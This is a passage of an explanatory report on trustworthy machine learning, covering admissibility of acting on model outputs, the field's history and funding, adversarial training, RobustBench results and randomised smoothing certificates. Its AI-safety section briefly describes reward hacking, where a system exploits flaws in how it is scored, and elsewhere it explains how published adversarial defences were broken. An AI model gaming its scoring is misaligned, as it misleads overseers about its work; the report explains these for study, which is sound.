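# Trustworthy machine learning: the aims and limits of research on robustness, calibration and uncertainty

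## What is trustworthy machine learning, and what would make one output fit to act on?

Trustworthy machine learning is the research field that studies properties of learned models beyond accuracy, including robustness, calibration, fairness, privacy and explainability. Its researchers work on models that read medical scans, assess loan applications, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language, where mistakes can harm people. Most of what researchers can prove or measure describes how a model behaves over many cases, but a doctor or loan officer has to decide what to do in a single case. It is hard to determine how far facts about many cases can settle that decision.

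### Models, distributions and test sets

A learned model is a rule for turning an input into an output, which a computer works out from examples. To build software that recognises pneumonia, for instance, a programmer collects X-rays labelled with the right answer instead of writing down what pneumonia looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers on these examples, called the training set, match the labels as closely as possible. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes in a training set and returns a predictor. The predictor therefore depends on which examples are in the training set.

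The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell, a problem small enough to do by hand. The best rule is to guess whichever sex is more common at each number of rings, which means male up to eight rings and female from nine. This rule makes many mistakes because males and females often have the same number of rings, but no other rule based only on rings makes fewer.

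Counting every snail would defeat the purpose of predicting. Theorists therefore replace the population with a probability distribution, a mathematical description of how often each combination of input and right answer turns up, and treat every case, past or future, as a draw from it. A model's risk is then its expected loss over that distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X is the input, Y the right answer, f(X) the model's answer, and E the average over the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the long-run error rate.

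Nobody knows the true distribution of patients, so developers have to estimate the risk. The error on the training examples is usually too low an estimate, because the algorithm fitted the model to those examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and count the finished model's mistakes on them. These examples are the test set, and the share the model gets right is its test accuracy. Medical examples are scarce and expensive, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* warns that setting some aside for a test may not be reasonable in medicine.

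A short theorem explains why a test set is worth having. In the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives it, if the m test examples are independent draws from the distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 test patients and δ at 0.05, the last term is about 0.014, so the true error is at most 1.4 percentage points above the measured one. The bound holds however complicated the model is, but it requires that the developers built the model without seeing the test cases. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, records the worry that researchers overfit to well-known test sets over the years. The bound also requires future patients to come from the same distribution as the test patients.

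Both errors in that inequality are averages. Suppose the model is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 test patients, and makes 300 of its 500 mistakes among the 9,000 patients under eighty and the other 200 among the 1,000 who are older. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but its accuracy is about 97 per cent for the younger patients and 80 per cent for the older ones.

### The properties beyond accuracy

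Lists of what makes a model trustworthy differ. The Trustworthy ML Initiative, which runs seminars and gathers teaching material for newcomers, wants models that are explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal and robust as well as accurate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites seven characteristics from NIST, the US standards institute, and eight dimensions, including truthfulness and machine ethics, from TrustLLM, a benchmark for language models. In the Tübingen textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) cover performance outside the training distribution, explainability, uncertainty and evaluation. They leave out fairness, privacy, security, misuse, energy consumption and governance, though they call all of them core parts of the field.

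This report covers only robustness, calibration and uncertainty. A model is robust if its behaviour stays stable when its inputs or conditions change in specified ways. The change can be deliberate, as when someone alters an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it. It can also be a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use, which may occur when a hospital buys a new scanner. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90 per cent of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be correct. There are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss, and further study of the coin's past tosses will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better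 data could reduce it.

These three bear most directly on when to rely on an output. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) argues that the rest of the field depends on uncertainty, because a system that cannot signal when its conclusions are likely to be wrong is not robust, safe or accountable. That claim may be too strong for privacy, which even a very overconfident model can protect, but it seems right for the doctor's problem.

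### One patient, four questions

Take an invented hospital with a classifier, a model whose output is a category. This one reads a patient's scan, blood results and age, and puts out a probability that the patient has a certain disease. The number is the model's confidence. For a woman who came in this morning it is 90 per cent. There is a treatment, which works best early and harms people who do not have the disease. There is also a slower and more exact test, which takes two days. Four things the doctor might want to know are easy to run together:

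1. Is the model good on average?
2. Is it good for patients like this one?
3. Is this output right?
4. May the doctor act on it?

A test set can largely settle whether the model is good on average, provided that the test measured the right thing. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021) list the places where trust in an analysis can break down. The earliest is the step from a real-world goal to a goal on the available data. If the hospital's records mark everyone once treated for the disease as "diseased", the classifier has learned to predict past treatment, even though its test accuracy can be excellent.

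To judge whether the model is good for patients like this one, we have to count its errors within a narrower group, which makes the estimate less precise. If only 50 of the test patients share her age band and medical history, the same theorem gives a margin of 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the full test set. Someone also has to decide what "like this one" means. She could be grouped with women over seventy, with people who share her blood type or with patients who went through the new scanner, and the model may have a different error rate in each group.

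Whether this output is right depends on whether she has the disease. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, about ten of every hundred patients with a score of 90 per cent are healthy, and they have the same score as the other ninety. The doctor cannot tell from the score which group she is in, and will find out only later.

Whether the doctor may act on an output is a separate question from whether the output is true. Suppose a clerk attached another woman's scan to the patient's file, and both women happen to have the disease. The output is right about the patient only by luck, and nobody who knew of the mix-up would treat her on the basis of it. Now suppose instead that every check was in order and waiting was dangerous, so the doctor treated her, but she turned out to be one of the ten for whom the output was wrong. The doctor was still entitled to rely on it. Mucsányi and colleagues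 give a related example in which ten AI doctors agree that a patient has stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. They suppose that most people would still want someone to point out the cancer in the images.

### Admissibility

The last of the four questions concerns admissibility. An output is admissible if a given person or system is entitled to act on it in a particular case and for a particular action. Admissibility depends on the use as well as the output, so the woman's 90 per cent could be admissible as a reason to order the slower test but not as a reason to operate.

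Whether a diagnosis is fit to act on depends on the probability that it is correct, the harm of treating a healthy patient or leaving a sick one untreated, and the available alternatives. A 90 per cent probability of disease may be too low to justify a dangerous treatment if an exact test is two days away, but it might be ample if there were no such test and the disease killed within a day.

Acting on an output also requires current evidence about the particular person it concerns. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, use a passport form to show how evidence can become outdated. A software assistant checks a woman's draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The record is still true of the earlier draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the form. Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish the reliability of a claim from justified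 reliance on it, which also requires current evidence, authority, and a check on what the action would change. Their mathematics takes the rules about evidence and authority as given, so someone who knows the field, such as passports or medicine, has to write them.

Finally, authority is the right of a particular person or system to take a particular action. A hospital's booking software has no authority to start a treatment, even if it has access to the same model output as a consultant who does.

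A higher probability can make up for higher stakes, up to a point, but not for missing authority. Booking software, for example, is no more authorised to prescribe at 99 per cent confidence than at 90. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, bases a protocol on this observation: failing any required condition blocks the action, however high the total score. Lavi proves that a system of weighted scores cannot in general reproduce this rule, though that is close to true by definition once some conditions count as strictly required. It is harder to decide which conditions should be strictly required in a hospital, and Lavi, an independent researcher promoting his own protocol, leaves that decision to each domain.

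"Admissibility" is not the field's standard term for this. Lavi uses "legitimacy", Alglave and Cousot use "justified reliance", and most machine-learning papers have no word for it. Some recent work does use "admissibility" in the sense meant here. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants, scores the admissibility of a proposed action separately from the correctness of the diagnosis behind it. The term is much older in the law of evidence, where a court that admits a document or testimony allows it to be used for a particular purpose in a particular trial. The jury may still disbelieve it. Legal admission is therefore a weaker permission than the doctor needs, because it only allows evidence to be weighed, and the doctor has to act.

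Statisticians use "admissible" in a different sense. In decision theory, a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, that is, does at least as well whatever the truth is and better for some possible truth. This is a weak property, and it describes a rule over all the data it might be applied to. A rule of treating every patient, whatever the scan shows, can be admissible because no other rule does better for the patients who are ill. The rest of this report does not use the word in this sense.

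### What each guarantee is about

The field's guarantees cover different things, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. In the table, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's behaviour that holds under stated assumptions. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers, here a short list of possible diagnoses, that contains the true answer with a frequency the user chooses. It requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Its guarantee may hold on average over all cases (marginal coverage) or for each kind of case separately (conditional coverage).

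| Guarantee | What it is about | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a property for all inputs | The model | Raising a certain blood value never lowers the score, whoever the patient is |
| Bound on the error rate | A distribution | At most so many mistakes per thousand patients, if future patients resemble the test patients |
| Marginal coverage | A distribution | The list of diagnoses contains the true one for 90 per cent of all patients |
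| Conditional coverage | A group | The list contains the true one for 90 per cent of patients over eighty, and for 90 per cent of the rest |
| Calibration | A group: everyone with the same score | Of the patients with a score of 90 per cent, about 90 in 100 have the disease |
| Robustness certificate | One input | No alteration of this scan below a stated size changes the classifier's answer |
| Admissibility | An action | This doctor may start this treatment for this patient now |

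The robustness certificate is the easiest of these to misunderstand, because it concerns the woman's own scan and so looks like the assurance the doctor wants. It guarantees only that small changes to the scan would not change the classifier's answer. The certificate can be valid even if the classifier has misread the scan, in which case the classifier would misread every slightly altered copy in the same way.

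## How did the field form, and who set its agenda?

The guarantees in that table grew out of research communities that at first had little to do with one another. Computer-security researchers wanted systems that withstand attack. Weather forecasters wanted the probabilities they gave to match how often the predicted weather occurred. A small group in machine learning used Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty in a model's predictions, while computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists studied which people automated decisions harm. Between about 2018 and 2023, funders and conference organisers brought much of this work together under the word "trustworthy". The word came from security researchers, who also won some of the first large grants, and this helps to explain why the field has studied attackers so closely.

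### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

The word "trustworthy" comes from work on ordinary software. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts the history with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the US National Academies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, opened a programme called Trusted Computing in 2001, followed by Cyber Trust in 2004, Trustworthy Computing in 2007 and a "secure and trustworthy" programme in 2011. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to a company white paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity.

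Wing was involved in much of this. She spent a sabbatical at Microsoft Research in 2002 and 2003, sat on Microsoft's academic advisory board for trustworthy computing, and in 2007 took charge of the NSF directorate that funds computer science, where she promoted the subject. Her paper is a short call for research, not a neutral history, but it shows that a leading figure in trustworthy computing saw the newer field as the same project with more goals.

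The older list had six properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing added accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, and ethics in collecting the data and using the system's results. She left the list open and warned that the goals can conflict. A hospital might accept a less accurate model in exchange for a fairer one, and some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. Calibration and uncertainty are not on the list. Wing discusses probability at length, but mainly as a difficulty in proving things about a model.

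Her own specialism is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program has some property. In the usual notation the task is to show that

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M might be a program that runs several tasks at once, and P the property that it never deadlocks, meaning that the tasks never get stuck waiting for each other. Wing proposed that for a learned model the statement should also name the data:

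D, M ⊨ P

Here D covers both the data developers used to build and test the model and the unseen data it will be used on. Wing argued that nobody should try to prove a property for every possible D, because a model is only meant to work on the kinds of data that occur in the world. Someone therefore has to describe the unseen data in advance. She saw that this could be circular, since the description may rest on the same assumptions as the model. She suggested checking the description with separate statistical tests, or starting with one simple enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

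Adding D changes what a user can conclude from a proof. A proof that a program never deadlocks covers every run, including this afternoon's. If P is instead a statement about an average over D, such as an error rate below 5 per cent, the proof does not apply to a single patient in the same way, even if D describes the hospital's patients perfectly. Some properties of learned models still concern single inputs, as a robustness certificate does. But much of the newer field cannot draw conclusions about a single case from a general proof in the way the older field usually could.

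### Forecasters, Bayesians and the study of harm

Meteorologists were checking probabilities against outcomes long before anyone spoke of trustworthy AI. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a method for scoring probability forecasts once the weather was known. Calibration in machine learning grew out of this work and still has the chance of rain as its textbook example.

The Bayesian strand dates from the early 1990s, when David MacKay and Radford Neal applied Bayesian statistics to neural networks. Ordinary training produces one set of model parameters. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over many sets that fit the training data, and measure how much their predictions differ on a new case. Large differences suggest that the training data were not enough to determine the answer, which is the epistemic uncertainty described earlier.

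Research on harm had a more public beginning. Wing cites reports of racial bias in risk scores used by US courts and of a recruiting tool biased against women. In March 2018 Chouldechova and Roth gathered experts to take stock of fairness research. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), they judged that the basic science was still "in a nascent state" despite the volume of papers. Governments soon adopted the wider vocabulary. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. People should be able to oversee an AI system, and someone should be answerable for its results. The system itself should be safe and robust, protect privacy and personal data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and take account of its effects on society and the environment.

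Calibration and uncertainty, the subjects forecasters and Bayesians worked on, have had a weaker place in the field than the other topics. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (2021), a survey for practitioners, covers robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) divides the subject into robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Robustness is on both lists and on the Trustworthy ML Initiative's, but neither calibration nor uncertainty is on any of the three. These lists are crude evidence, since an author may regard calibration as part of accuracy or reliability. The Tübingen textbook also gives uncertainty a large share of its pages. Still, the omission is odd in medicine, where doctors read a model's confidence every time they use it.

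### Who paid, and where researchers met

In 2018 the NSF's security programme funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at six American universities: Penn State, Berkeley, San Diego, Stanford, Wisconsin and Virginia. The project summary, *End-to-end Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, divides the work into three parts, each concerned with an adversary: malicious inputs to a finished model, attacks that corrupt the training data, and the abuse of models that generate images, text or sound. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme with a similar starting point, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Wing records that in October 2019 the NSF made "Trustworthy AI" one of six themes for its new national AI institutes, with a broader emphasis on reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

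The researchers who won this money also helped to decide what funders should pay for next. In January 2021 the NSF and its German counterpart, the DFG, held an invitation-only workshop on security and machine learning, and in May they put a draft of its conclusions to a wider academic audience. The final version, *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021), includes recommendations for future funding. Its contributors came from German universities and from four of the six universities in the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which counts the document among its own achievements. Funders commonly consult the people they fund, who know the subject best, but this tends to carry one community's view of the problem into the next round of grants. This document did, however, also include one full section on fairness and another on power and privacy.

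In 2020 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a workshop meant to bring together people from machine learning, computer security, data privacy, and fairness and ethics. Its organisers proposed that many problems in these areas are forms of one problem, the instability of learned models. A model that fails on new data has fitted its training examples too closely, a model that leaks private information has memorised particular people's records, and an adversarial example exploits the fact that a tiny change to an input can alter the answer.

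This gives mathematicians in the different areas something in common, but the organisers also wanted it to cover bias, which fits less well because a model can be stable and still treat one group of patients badly.

The Trustworthy ML Initiative had a more practical aim. Its founders thought that newcomers faced too many papers with no clear route through them, and that early-career researchers had trouble getting noticed. They saw it as a complement to existing conferences on fairness and ethics. Security still came first in the name of the field's own conference, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which the engineers' association IEEE first held in February 2023.

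### The agendas from AI safety

AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, developed alongside this work and took up some of the same problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five safety problems. A system may cause harmful side effects while pursuing its goal. It may exploit a flaw in how its designers score it, which is known as reward hacking. Its work may be too extensive or too difficult for people to check, and it may do damage while trying out new actions. Finally, it may meet conditions unlike those of its training, which is known as distribution shift. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit this paper with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligent machines into a technical research programme. Distribution shift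 is also a problem for ordinary hospitals, regardless of what their staff think about superintelligence.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both this paper and the 2016 one. Robustness covered rare events as well as attackers. For instance, a self-driving car trained on millions of ordinary stop signs may still misread one that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

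Hendrycks and colleagues placed calibration under monitoring because, as in the doctor's case, a person who supervises a model needs to know when to trust it and when to override it, and will otherwise defer to it too much. Models were often overconfident, and they thought the harder task was to keep confidence accurate on data unlike the training data. The calibration they ask for makes a model's probabilities more representative of its "overall behavior", but that is only part of what a supervisor needs to decide whether to override a particular prediction.

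Whether robustness belongs to AI safety depends heavily on who defines the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers that had appeared by November 2023, selected from 2,666 database results and 117 papers found through citations. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, the largest of which covered noise and outliers in data. Adversarial attacks and shifting distributions were separate types. They conclude that AI safety has long included everyday engineering problems as well as threats to human survival. Their sample supports the claim that such work exists under that name, but it can't reliably show how much there is, because their search terms included words beginning with "robust".

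Other counts depend just as much on where they draw the boundary of AI safety. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric study, used "adversarial examples" as its only search phrase for robustness, so it could count papers that did not mention safety. For *Whose Safety?*, by contrast, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into four classes, and they put robustness and uncertainty for narrow or deployed models in a class called reliability, separate from safety. Their safety class covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, but because the classes are separate, this is not evidence that research on robustness or calibration grew too.

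### What the field rewards

Machine-learning researchers build their careers largely on papers at a few conferences. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what such papers claim as their merits. They took the 100 most cited papers from two of the main conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. Performance came up as a merit in 96 per cent of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Only 15 per cent explained how the project met a need in society, and one paper discussed possible harm. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019.

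Annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The papers also cover machine learning in general, and most of the institutions described above came later. But people who work on robustness or calibration send their papers to the same conferences, so they probably face similar expectations.

Adversarial robustness meets those expectations unusually well. In the standard problem, an attacker may change an image only by a small amount, measured by a mathematical norm such as the largest change to any pixel. Researchers then report the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the best attack they can find. Anyone can repeat the measurement on a public set of images. A defence that raises this share or an attack that lowers it is enough for a paper, and later attacks have lowered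 the share reported for many published defences.

The organisers of the ICLR workshop complained that much of the work concentrated on well-defined problems that were convenient for mathematicians but "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems". They invited unfinished ideas and in effect waived the usual requirement that a paper match the guarantees of established methods.

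Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated this with two examples. The writer of a malicious program does not need it to resemble a harmless one, because it only has to get past the detector. Someone who wants to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture, which is a much larger change than the standard problem allows. Even specialists disagreed about which attackers are realistic, a question that McDaniel and colleagues describe as one of the most controversial in machine learning security.

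The right kind of stability also depends on the job. In Wing's example, a model that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent, whereas a model that inspects cars at the factory should react to it. A benchmark applies the same standard to every job. In the invented hospital, the most likely threats to the woman's diagnosis are a new scanner, a poor image or a file with the wrong scan attached. A model could do very well in the standard attack contest without being any safer against these.

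The simplified problem still has merits. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that work on simplified problems helps to drive progress, and they advise only against settling on a single simplification. A clear metric lets researchers show that a defence has failed, which is harder when the goal is as vague as "safe in a hospital". The metric is much less useful for showing that the problem was worth solving.

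Other parts of the literature show a similar tendency. Silva and Oduro report that 94 per cent of the safety papers in their sample rely on automated metrics, and that 11 per cent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Since they counted robustness and uncertainty separately, these figures describe neighbouring fields more than this one. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment, while algorithms tested in practice frequently lacked such guarantees.

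### Do the subfields talk to one another?

Researchers often say that the field is divided. McDaniel and colleagues complained of "fragmented communities" and noted that people who work on formal verification rarely attend the same conferences as people who work on machine learning. They were experienced insiders, but they were also making a case for more joint funding.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure one such division, between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including SaTML, and used 216 keywords and then a language model to select the 6,442 relevant ones, which had 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if it matched keywords from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both, and labelled the authors in the same way. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between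 people in the same camp. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps, so those connections depend on few people.

However, 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in the same data were classed as mixed. That label requires only one keyword from each list anywhere in an author's papers, and shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence of contact than a shared project. Even so, it is hard to describe these authors as two isolated camps when half of them fit neither. The study supports a narrower claim, that specialists in safety and specialists in ethics seldom write papers together.

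The evidence is thinner still for the subjects of this report. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts they reviewed, and found four clusters. One covered adversarial attack and defence, and a separate one covered the robustness of ordinary classifiers to noise. Two groups that both use the word "robust" therefore appear to write in rather different vocabularies. But the map does not show who collaborates with whom, and Roytburg and Miller's division into safety and ethics cannot show how often people who study robustness work with people who study calibration.

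The word "trustworthy" may label the subfields more than it connects them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of 254 studies, placed 95 under privacy and security and only 28 under trustworthy AI, and most of those 28 were literature surveys. At the ethics conferences, the word also covers more than the model. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) examined 43 articles from two of them, AIES and FAccT. In 20 articles the person who trusts was a user of a particular system, and in 12 a citizen. Nineteen articles linked trustworthiness to data sources, and 12 linked it to the institutions that develop the system.

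The gap between communities also affects the people who have to use the results. By 2021, McDaniel and colleagues, including some of the security researchers who had helped set the agenda, had listed this difficulty among the field's open problems. They wrote that one obstacle to verifying learned models is that it is hard to draw practical conclusions from a verified property, for instance about who is liable for a mistake. They added that it is unclear how such properties relate to "the specific outputs of models".

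## What has robustness research achieved, and what do its guarantees cover?

Researchers have come closest to proving something about a specific output in their work on robustness. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. After more than a decade of research, the best models still fail on about a quarter of the images in the best-known test. The proofs are sound, but they cover much smaller changes to an image than a hospital should expect from a new scanner.

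### The worst case around one image

To define adversarial robustness, researchers draw a small ball around an input. The ball contains every altered version that they want the model to handle, and they take the model's worst loss anywhere inside it:

worst-case loss at x = max of loss(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and ε is the budget, the largest change an attacker may make. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of a change δ. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. Another, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

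The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This means the attacker may change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can try every possible change, even to a photograph with only 3,072 colour values, so researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches the changes within the budget for one that causes a mistake. A better attack might succeed where this one fails, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

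### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each training image. The outer one is to find model parameters, θ, that keep the loss low in spite of those changes. With the CIFAR-10 settings in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a training run goes roughly like this:

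1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image, compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, bring it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

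Ten rounds of attack make each adjustment to the model take about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The attacks find a bad change to the input but not necessarily the worst one, so the method does not prove that the model is robust. It also has its own form of overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks soon after the developers first reduce the size of the adjustments, then falls as training continues.

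Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14 when Bunzel compared only models of exactly the same design. In the invented hospital, a loss of eight points would mean eight more wrong answers per hundred patients, which is a large increase in errors to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

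### Broken defences and a standard test

For years, researchers published defences that other researchers soon broke. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, an early favourite, and how Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. Many of these defences relied on gradient masking, which made it hard for an attack to compute which changes to an input would raise the loss. The changes that fooled the model still existed, and an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, could find them another way.

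The pattern has continued with a newer defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that its robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random steps. Talluri is an independent researcher presenting his own testing software, and his review draws on nine sources, but both the researchers who build defences and those who attack them accept the main events.

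In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, so that researchers would not test their own defences with badly tuned attacks. They tried it on more than fifty defended models, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than earlier tests had, often by more than ten percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks.

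In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71 per cent under attack. The best accuracy under attack was 66.56 per cent in 2021 and 71.07 per cent in 2023, according to an older copy of the leaderboard on a web page by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66 per cent.

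The stronger attacks matter because they can change how models rank. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28 per cent on AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. Bunzel still quotes the higher figure and calls the model the most robust.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record, which they reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry later than 2024, which may mean that the method has little room left to improve, or only that researchers have moved on to language models.

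Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the effects of model size and data, and these curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy levels off near the same point, because some altered images no longer match their labels. If an attacker can turn a blurry cat into a blurry dog within the permitted amount of change, a model that still classifies the image as a cat is wrong, even though its prediction is stable.

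The ranking also depends on the budget, which is the size of the change an attacker is permitted to make. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, and found that the curves of different models cross. At budgets other than RobustBench's, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. A hospital that picked the top model would also be picking a budget, probably without knowing it. Results are worse when a test mixes different kinds of attack. Dai and colleagues, cited by Talluri, tested 16 models against nine attacks at twenty strengths, and under the worst of them the models did worse than random guessing.

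### Randomised smoothing

A certificate covers every change in the ball, including those that no attack has found, so it avoids the cycle in which new attacks break existing defences. Randomised smoothing is the certification method that works best on large models, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in an image and records the classifier's answer. It repeats this many thousands of times and outputs the most common answer. The whole procedure counts as a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies only to this new classifier.

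Let pA be the probability of the most common answer under the noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.9 gives about 1.28.

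The formula holds because altering the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. However complicated the classifier is, this can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. The runner-up can therefore become as probable as the top class only once 2r/σ reaches the original value of Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which happens at r = R.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and pA is 0.9 and pB 0.1. Then

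R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Whether a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is large or small depends on how the change is spread over the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half of one grey level out of 255. RobustBench's usual budget for ImageNet allows the attacker to move every value by four levels, an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, which is more than nine times the certified radius. But the certificate would also cover a change of 163 levels to one value.

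A much larger radius is hard to get. The user can only estimate pA from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen statistical confidence. With σ at 0.5, even if the classifier gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 1.9. More noise would increase it, but a σ of 0.5 is already half the brightness range, and noise at that level hides much of the picture.

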